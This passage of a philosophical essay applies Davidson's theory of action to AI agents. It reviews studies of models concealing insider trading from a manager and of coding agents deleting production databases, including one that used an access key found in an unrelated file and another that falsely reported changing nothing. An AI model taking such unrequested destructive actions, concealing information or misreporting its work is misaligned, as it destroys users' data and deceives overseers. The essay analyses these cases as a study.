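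Jacopin tried to reproduce the result about Claude in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a different rhyme changed the rhyme only when he added it immediately before the model wrote the rhyming word. When he added it at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. He also replaced the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. Jacopin doesn't take this to refute Anthropic's finding, since his models and tools were much smaller.

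His 703 lines illustrate causal deviance well. A state that represented a word caused the model to write that word, but it didn't work as a plan for the end of the line. It was more like the climber's nerves, which opened his hand without his deciding to let go. In Claude, the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. That is close to what Peacocke and others required of the right kind of cause, so it supports the claim that the planned word caused the line in something like the right way. It doesn't show that Claude had a reason for wanting to end with "rabbit".

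Jacopin's results also partly support the charge of fragility. In one of his tests, swapping one added feature for another raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its original value to 33,860 times. A researcher who chose the weaker feature might have concluded that the model had no state of the relevant kind.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's choices follow from what it seems to believe and want. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions.

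They estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its inner states. To estimate how much it valued each position, they worked backwards from its choices, much as Davidson's interpreter does. Let V(s, a) be the value of the position that action a leads to from position s, and let a* be the action the model takes. The belief–action gap is:

R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a*)]

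E is a move's average value across the positions the model may believe it is in, weighted by how likely it seems to think each one is. Suppose the model seems to give equal chances to two squares. Moving up is worth 6 from one and 4 from the other, so it is worth 5 on average, while moving left is worth 3 from both. If the model moves left, the gap between the best move and its own is 2. A gap of zero means the model did what its estimated beliefs and values favored.

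The model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs better when it reasoned first. The average gap between them was 0.268, compared with 0.467 when the researchers made it act without reasoning. But those beliefs looked less precise after reasoning, as the accuracy with which the model's exact position could be read from its inner state fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The better fit therefore doesn't seem to come from the model having a clearer idea of where it was.

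The study separates having a reason from acting on it, although the estimates are rough. Even when the model reasoned first, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still tried to go through it. People also ignore things they know, so three failures don't show that the model has no beliefs. If the model ignored its own reports most of the time, Davidson would say that we had misinterpreted it.

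The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose an action immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model eventually stated its choice in the text, its preference had usually settled about 500 tokens earlier. This looks more like commitment than anything in the rhyming experiments. However, changes of preference rarely came with corrected beliefs. The accuracy of the model's reports about its situation changed in only 14 of 682 cases.

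The commitment was also easy to undo. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's preference when it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more. People who intend to do something don't usually change their minds because of one unsupported assertion.

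Okcu and colleagues also tested what caused the model's choice. When they gave the model one situation together with its reasoning from another, it usually preferred the action that matched the reasoning, even though that reasoning was about the wrong situation. Written reasoning therefore affects what the model does and isn't just an explanation added afterwards. Editing the model's internal state directly to steer it towards a particular action worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random change. The researchers conclude that information can be present in a model without governing its behavior, and say that they use words like "belief" and "preference" only as labels for what they measured.

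### The reason a model has and the reason it acts on

The AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward, with MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues, proposed a formal definition of the intention with which an AI system acts. Roughly, as *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) explains, a system intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome already been certain. Suppose a user says he is having a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice when he says that one is already coming, then by this definition it intended to get him to call one.

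This test separates what a system aims at from side effects. The electrician who turns on a light to test a circuit would flip the switch even if the room were already bright, so she doesn't intend to brighten it. But the test relies on conditionals, as the account of why Mary ate her asparagus did, and it doesn't settle what makes them true. GPT-4 might change its advice because it wants the man to get help, or because people in its training text don't tell someone to call an ambulance twice.

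In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asks what causes a model's answers, citing Davidson's distinction between a reason that only makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone acts. In most of his experiments, a model plays a trading system called Alpha, which receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. The model must later report to a manager, Amy, whether it had inside information. Saying no could let Alpha keep its profits, so a desire for profit would make sense of that answer. Shkolnikov asks whether such a desire causes it. He used two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured which answer each favored before chance could affect the choice.

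One experiment varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. The models more strongly preferred to conceal it when she didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though no money depended on the answer. So the possibility of misleading her affected the models' preferences. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was worded positively and 8 when it was worded negatively.

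Another experiment gave Alpha the objective of maximizing its returns. If the model concealed the tip in order to make money, this objective should have made it less likely to do so when concealment would lose money. For Gemma, the objective increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when it meant forgoing them. For Qwen, the figures were 9 and 4. Shkolnikov concludes that the objective affected the answers, but not in the way it would affect someone pursuing it. The comparison was exploratory, because the models didn't reliably take in how the payoffs worked. The increase was also smaller when concealment lost money, so the objective may have had some of its expected effect.

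The prompt gave the model an objective that would justify concealment, and the objective made concealment more likely. Davidson also requires that it do so in the right way, which is doubtful here, because the objective made concealment somewhat more likely even when concealment defeated it. A further experiment compared prompts that gave only the objective and the model's circumstances with prompts that also told the model to hide the source of its information. The added instruction raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. These models evidently followed an instruction to conceal much more readily than they adopted concealment as a means to an end.

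Chance raises a different problem. Shkolnikov showed the models a log containing seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. Sometimes a model preferred the true answer, "yes", but the random choice of a token produced "no". The program usually made "no" unavailable, but when it didn't, this happened about one time in five. The false answer is then a little like coffee that I spill because you jiggle my hand. Davidson could still count it as an action if the model was intentionally answering the question, just as misreading a sign is an action if you were intentionally reading it.

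Shkolnikov sets a stricter condition for agency than Davidson does. He defines agency as behavior driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that no experiment has shown this, because prompts and training data could have supplied every objective so far. Davidson doesn't require agents to be the source of their own desires. Larry may want a haircut because his mother told him he needed one, but he still goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. Similarly, a model could act on an objective that came from a prompt or training data. The experiments with Alpha give a better reason for doubt, since the objective may have belonged only to the character the model was playing.

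### Telling intended words from inserted ones

Researchers have also tested something close to Davidson's condition on knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test of whether Claude models can tell a word they meant to write from one that somebody else put in their reply. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually said the word was an accident.

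The model might have worked this out from the text alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To check, the researchers put a representation of bread into the model's activity before the inserted word. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had thought of bread. Adding the representation after the inserted word had no such effect. So the model's answer about whether it meant a word depends partly on its internal activity before that word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, showed this most strongly.

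This is some evidence for knowledge that doesn't depend only on observation, which Anscombe thought agents must have of their intentional actions. But the experiment also shows that such knowledge can easily go wrong, because the model explained a word it hadn't chosen by claiming an intention that the researchers had planted. In another experiment, the researchers added a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time, although it never reported one when they had added nothing.

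Shkolnikov found that models will also report choices they never made. He told them to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and couldn't have chosen differently between runs. Yet when he asked afterwards what it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten options. When he instead wrote a choice into the text beforehand, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model that says "I chose seven" may therefore be making the choice as it answers.

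Models can also be wrong about how they do something. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the one. Anthropic found that it had instead combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Davidson could allow this, since I can tie my shoelaces without being able to say how my fingers move. The model knew that it was adding, even though it gave the wrong method.

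These are all reports that a model makes afterwards, whereas Davidson was concerned with what people know while they are acting. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence about whether models have such knowledge. The researchers developed a way to list the words that a model's inner state makes it likely to say later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. When the researchers began a model's reply with text that went against its preferences, its inner state contained "BUT". The model was apparently keeping track of its task, and of a conflict between its preferences and what it was writing. A washing machine also keeps track of how far it has got, so the model's tracking would count as knowing what it is doing only if the model also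 had reasons for doing it.

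## What an AI agent's actions would be

If an AI agent can intend things, and its intentions cause what it writes, we can ask the same questions about it that Davidson asked about the queen, including how many actions it performs and when it has finished.

In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a short request. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone. The next morning, customers arrived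 to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

### Counting the actions

The agent wrote a request, which made Railway's computers delete the volume. That erased the live database, and the rental businesses lost their bookings. On the identity view, the agent performed one action, which we can describe as writing the request, deleting the volume, erasing the database or disrupting Saturday's business. Looking for the key was a separate, earlier action, just as loading a gun is separate from firing it.

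Goldman would count at least four acts, each generating the next. The agent also broke an instruction never to guess when it wrote the request based on a guess. Goldman would count this as a further act, on a separate branch of the tree. Beardsley would not, since breaking the rule had no further effect of its own.

On the component view, the agent finished erasing the database in seconds but went on disrupting the rental businesses until Saturday. If Crane had closed the session on Friday night, the agent would still have been disrupting those businesses after it had stopped running. This is the problem of the acting dead, and it is likely to be common with AI agents, many of which run only as long as a task takes.

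Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the deleted data from separate disaster backups. Until then, Crane had only a three-month-old backup, and the agent seemed to have destroyed three months of bookings. Bennett's account of how a shooting becomes a killing fits this case well, because Friday's deletion would have become a permanent loss if Railway had kept no other copy.

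These counts don't depend on what the agent is made of. The three views disagree about the PocketOS agent in the same way they disagree about the poisoner.

### Three ways of erasing a database

Davidson's three ways of spilling coffee have counterparts here. An agent might erase live data on purpose, as the PocketOS agent would have done if it had known that the volume held the live database and had wanted to get rid of that database.

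An agent might also mistake live data for something else, as I might mistake coffee for tea. Fortune (2026) reports that an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small mistake in setting up his new laptop, the agent erased the live system instead of duplicates. If the agent intentionally deleted what it took to be duplicates, then by Davidson's test, erasing the live system was its action.

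The PocketOS agent seems to have made a similar mistake. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence, because models also make up reasons for words that researchers have inserted into their replies. A log from the time is better evidence. Wisp, a blogging software company, used one to find out what had emptied its database, as it describes in *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*. Just before running the command that emptied the database, the company's coding agent had written, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." The command compared versions of the database's structure using a scratch database, which it wiped first, and the agent had specified the live database as the scratch one. Afterwards the agent wrote that the live system was healthy and that it had changed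 nothing.

Wisp's agent resembles the officer who presses a button to order tea but fires a torpedo. It didn't mean to delete anything, whereas the PocketOS agent meant to delete a volume and was wrong about what that would affect. But Wisp's agent did mean to run the command, so wiping the database was still its action by Davidson's test.

Some deletions are more like slips of the tongue. Herter's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (2026) describes an OpenAI coding model that was supposed to clear some temporary folders. Its script contained a backslash where Windows PowerShell needed a different character, so the command line interpreted the backslash as the top level of the drive and deleted everything on it. This is like saying "your bat is on hackwards" without meaning to. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained some of a later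 model's deletions by saying that the model "makes an honest mistake". If Davidson is right that making a mistake means failing at something you are trying to do, Sottiaux's explanation implies that the model had an intention.

A counterpart of the jiggled hand is harder to find. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, describes a Windows user who asked OpenAI's Codex agent to check the files from earlier sessions. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash, a program that carries out typed commands, ran the stored text as a command, and the user's home folder was deleted. The agent hadn't composed the destructive command, but presumably it had issued a command to inspect the files, and this set Bash going. If agents cause whatever their actions cause, the agent deleted the folder, and its case is again like that of the officer who wanted tea.

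In a clearer parallel case, a faulty tool sends a deletion request while the agent is waiting for a reply, so nothing the agent wrote causes the deletion. In an intermediate case, the tool receives "list the files" and passes on "delete the files". The agent's output does cause this deletion, but only because of the fault. It seems best to say that the agent caused the deletion without deleting anything, as Annie caused Ben's house to flood without flooding it. Davidson's rule about effects needs the same restriction here as for killing.

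Madden (2026) wrote *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* for Prisma, whose tool wiped Wisp's database. He blames such losses on the tools rather than the agents, because the older tools erased data too easily. He may be right about the fault, but this doesn't settle who erased the data. If a car's pedals are badly designed and the driver presses the wrong one, the driver has still driven the car into the wall.

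### What the agent does directly

If the PocketOS agent acted, it performed a basic action, meaning one it did not perform by doing something else. The three candidates are computing, writing the text of the request, and running the command.

Davidson was thinking of mental arithmetic when he wrote about computing. The multiplications that produce a model's next word are more like the events in a person's brain. The agent doesn't choose them as a means of writing the request. If it knows about them at all, it knows them only under a trivial description, such as "whatever it takes to write this".

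Running the command is a better candidate for the agent's basic action, since developers train models to use tools, and a model with enough practice might run a command as directly as a person ties a shoelace. But on Davidson's view, the basic action is writing the text. If the connection to Railway had failed, the agent would have written the same request without deleting anything, just as someone who presses a stuck switch moves a finger without flipping the switch. Davidson's remark about bodies would become the claim that such an agent never does more than write, and the rest is up to the computers that receive the text.

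The same line of text in a programming tutorial would delete nothing. Here, writing the line was a way of deleting a volume because Cursor had connected the model to tools that could send the request, and the model could access a valid key.

Writing a single request need not count as dozens of basic actions just because the model runs once for every token. As Hornsby argued about the man buttering toast, dividing up a process isn't the same as dividing up what the agent intends. If the agent intended anything, it was presumably to send the request, not to write each fragment of it.

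Davidson's argument about the queen requires only an act that we can redescribe by its effects, so the agent doesn't need a body for the argument to apply. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), also sees no reason in principle why an artificial system must have bodily agency before it can reason or solve problems, even though humans and other animals must.

Having a body makes it easier to say where a person's own contribution ends, which for most purposes is at the skin. With the PocketOS agent, we could draw the line around the model, around the model and the program that picks each token, or around these and the tools. If we draw it around the model alone, the agent only scores possible tokens and doesn't write its own text. So we need to know what the agent is before we can identify its basic actions.

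### Who deleted the database

A model such as Claude Opus 4.6 is a fixed set of numbers that many people use at once. If the model were the agent, it would have believed, in Crane's session, that the deletion would affect only staging, while having no beliefs about PocketOS in thousands of other sessions. It would also have had many conflicting aims. Davidson required an agent's beliefs and desires to fit together, so the copy running in Crane's session is a better candidate for the agent than the model is.

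But that copy keeps very little information by itself. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The running copy similarly relies on the text of the session, which Cursor feeds back to it. Cursor also supplied the tools for searching files and sending commands. This dependence is a reason to count the running copy and its tools together as the agent.

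Another candidate for the agent is the character that the model presents. Crane received an explanation in the first person, and the "I" in it may refer to the helpful assistant that Anthropic trains the model to portray. But a character can't delete a database. If an actor playing Hamlet mistakes a real sword for a prop and stabs a colleague with it, the stabbing is the actor's action, not Hamlet's.

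The running copy with its tools seems the best choice, because it is the smallest thing that had the apparent belief about staging and could carry out the deletion. Barandiaran and Almendros might reply that it isn't a single thing. They find it hard to say what "the system" is in a language model, because there is the input, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, and hardware that works the same way whatever it is processing. This is a serious worry, although a person's cells also remain the same cells whatever the person is thinking.

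Companies can act too, for instance when an employee signs a contract on their behalf. But as far as anyone knows, nobody at Anthropic or Cursor meant to do anything to PocketOS's volume, under any description. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page has an entry for a similar deletion in July 2026. It lists Anthropic as the developer, the person who ran the agent as a deployer, and Claude Opus 5 as an "implicated system". These labels record how each was involved, but not which of them erased the data.

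Davidson's footnote about Jones, who gets Smith to shoot Clifford, helps us think about the humans involved. Davidson was certain that Jones hadn't shot Clifford, but left open whether Jones had killed him. The case is a problem for his rule that agents cause what their actions cause, because Jones's action led to Clifford's death and we may not want to say that Jones caused it. Davidson answered that we could then also deny that Jones's *action* caused the death. This would mean that causation is not always transitive, so one event could cause a second and the second a third without the first causing the third.

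If the PocketOS software is an agent like Smith, Crane didn't delete the volume. There is even less reason to say he did than to say Jones shot Clifford, since Jones wanted Clifford shot. But if the software is not an agent, nobody else's intentional action comes between Crane's instructions and the loss of the data. By the accordion effect, Crane then erased his own company's database when he asked for some routine work. Anyone who denies that AI systems act has to accept this or find a reason to say that Crane only caused the loss.

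Whether we say that someone did what they ordered another to do depends partly on the verb. We say that a king built a castle although masons laid every stone, but we don't say that he shot someone if his soldier pulled the trigger. "Delete" is like "build" here, since if Crane had told the agent to delete the volume, it would be natural to say that Crane deleted it, even if the agent did too. The developers helped to make the deletion possible by training the model, but they didn't delete the volume, just as a gunsmith who made Smith's rifle hasn't shot Clifford.

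### Whether the system can act at all

All of this assumes that the agent can act. Wong distinguishes two questions that philosophers usually treat as one: which of a system's behavior is its own doing and which merely happens to it (the problem of action), and whether the system can act at all (the problem of agenthood). Philosophers have mostly discussed healthy adults, who obviously can act, so they have started with the problem of action. With an artificial system, we have to settle the problem of agenthood first.

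Wong imagines a machine that produces one output because of what it has learned and another because of a glitch in a circuit. We can tell these apart, but that doesn't show that the machine is active in any substantial sense when it produces the first. Similarly, we can tell whether a vending machine dropped a can because you put in a coin or because you kicked it, without thinking that the machine ever acts. The counterparts of the coffee cases therefore give us no evidence that AI agents act, although we can use them to classify the agents' behavior if the agents do act.

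Wong describes two usual ways to decide whether something is an agent. One is to find out how creatures that clearly act are organized inside, then look for the same organization in the machine. This may wrongly exclude agents that are built differently. The other is to ask whether the machine behaves as if it were acting, but people see agency too readily. In a 1944 experiment, they saw it in simple shapes moving on a screen. Wong recommends using both methods, since we would stop calling something an agent if we found nothing inside it that could support the description.

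### Agency without intention

Some philosophers think that acting doesn't require intentions. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that even certain single-celled organisms act. In Wong's summary, their behavior is action because the whole organism coordinates it, rather than just one of its parts producing it. To solve a problem, the PocketOS agent found a key and used it in a request, which looks like coordinated behavior. But Burge was describing organisms, where it is usually clear what the whole is.

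Another approach is to look at how a system learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various outputs, gets a score called a reward for each, and gradually comes to favor the outputs that lead to more reward. Wong, citing the philosopher Patrick Butlin, suggests that such a system seems to have goals of its own in some sense. Developers train chatbots partly this way. One difficulty is that the PocketOS agent's training was over before it started work, so it wasn't earning any reward when it deleted the volume. A defender of this approach could compare the agent to a dog that still fetches sticks long after its owner stopped giving it treats.

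The philosopher Luciano Floridi says language models have "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros explain his view, an agent must be able to do certain things without outside control. The PocketOS agent seems to qualify, since Crane complained that it had acted "entirely on its own initiative".

Barandiaran and Almendros think this definition may be too broad, because not everything a system produces is an action. They contrast reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it by the wind. Floridi can exclude the second case because the wind is an outside force, but spasms are harder to exclude because nothing outside the body controls them.

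Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for agency themselves:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what counts as good or bad for it depends on what it needs to keep itself going.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its behavior towards its surroundings, which it regulates according to those needs.

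A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions because it makes its own membrane, needs sugar to survive, and steers towards the sugar. Language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them. They fail the second because their goals come from training, and they run no risk of falling apart if they do badly. They partly meet the third when a program runs them in a loop, since they then respond to their own earlier output as well as to the user. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models carry out "operations", which are defined from outside, not actions. On their view, the deletion at PocketOS was an operation.

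The second condition is the most questionable. A hunger striker acts, although what she does threatens her survival. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that people also maintain an identity made up of habits and projects, and a hunger strike may express that identity. But if the identity needn't be biological, an AI agent that kept up its own projects for years might meet the condition. They also argue that language models never realize they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. That fits Wisp's agent, which reported that all was well. It fits less well with the many coding agents that run a test, find that it fails and correct their work, though one could call the test result a prompt.

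Davidson's reasons for doubting that machines act are different. He would deny that the bacterium acts, since it has no beliefs, but would accept that a Dennett made of silicon chips acts, whether or not the chips maintained themselves. His doubts and those of Barandiaran and Almendros can't be combined into a stronger case against AI agency, because each side rejects the other's test.

### Blame and moral status

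After the deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a "rogue customer AI" with a key that gave it full permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote on Railway's behalf that the agent had "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence called it a "next word predictor machine". These two views of the agent are hard to reconcile, but Railway didn't need to choose between them to fix the problem. It now delays deletions like this one by 48 hours so customers can undo them, which would help just as much if a person had sent the request.

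Even if the agent deleted the database, it doesn't follow that it was to blame. A toddler who throws a spoon is acting, but we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. To be blameworthy, an agent must at least be able to understand why it should have acted differently and to act on that understanding. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which shows that it could state them, but they hadn't stopped it from sending the request.

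Even if the agent acted, that would not excuse anyone else. Jones shares the responsibility for Clifford's death although Smith fired the gun, and a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone. Crane complained that Railway's key allowed far more than he had created it for, that the system asked for no confirmation, and that the backups were in the same volume as the data. None of these complaints depends on whether the software acted. Likewise, people can be responsible for what a machine brings about even if the machine never acts, just as I can be responsible for a stove I forgot to turn off.

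Agency may matter more for moral status, which something has if we ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. In "AI Wellbeing" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. They focus on language model agents that store their plans and observations and consult them when deciding what to do. They think such agents plausibly have beliefs and desires. On one leading theory of wellbeing, an individual's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, so an agent with desires can be better or worse off.

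This argument fits Davidson's account of action closely. If the PocketOS agent acted in his sense, it wanted something, perhaps to solve the login problem. On the desire theory, failing to solve it was slightly bad for the agent. This doesn't follow on the minimal accounts, because a bacterium can act in Burge's sense without wanting anything. So if we make it easier to count as an agent, we learn less about something's moral status from finding that it is one.

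Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that has no experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this view, but it is attractive, and an account of action gives us no reason to drop it. Davidson's conditions for acting don't mention feelings, so even if a machine met them all, people who think wellbeing requires consciousness would still need to know whether it was conscious. Agency also isn't necessary for moral status, since a newborn baby who feels pain matters morally even if she can't yet intend anything.
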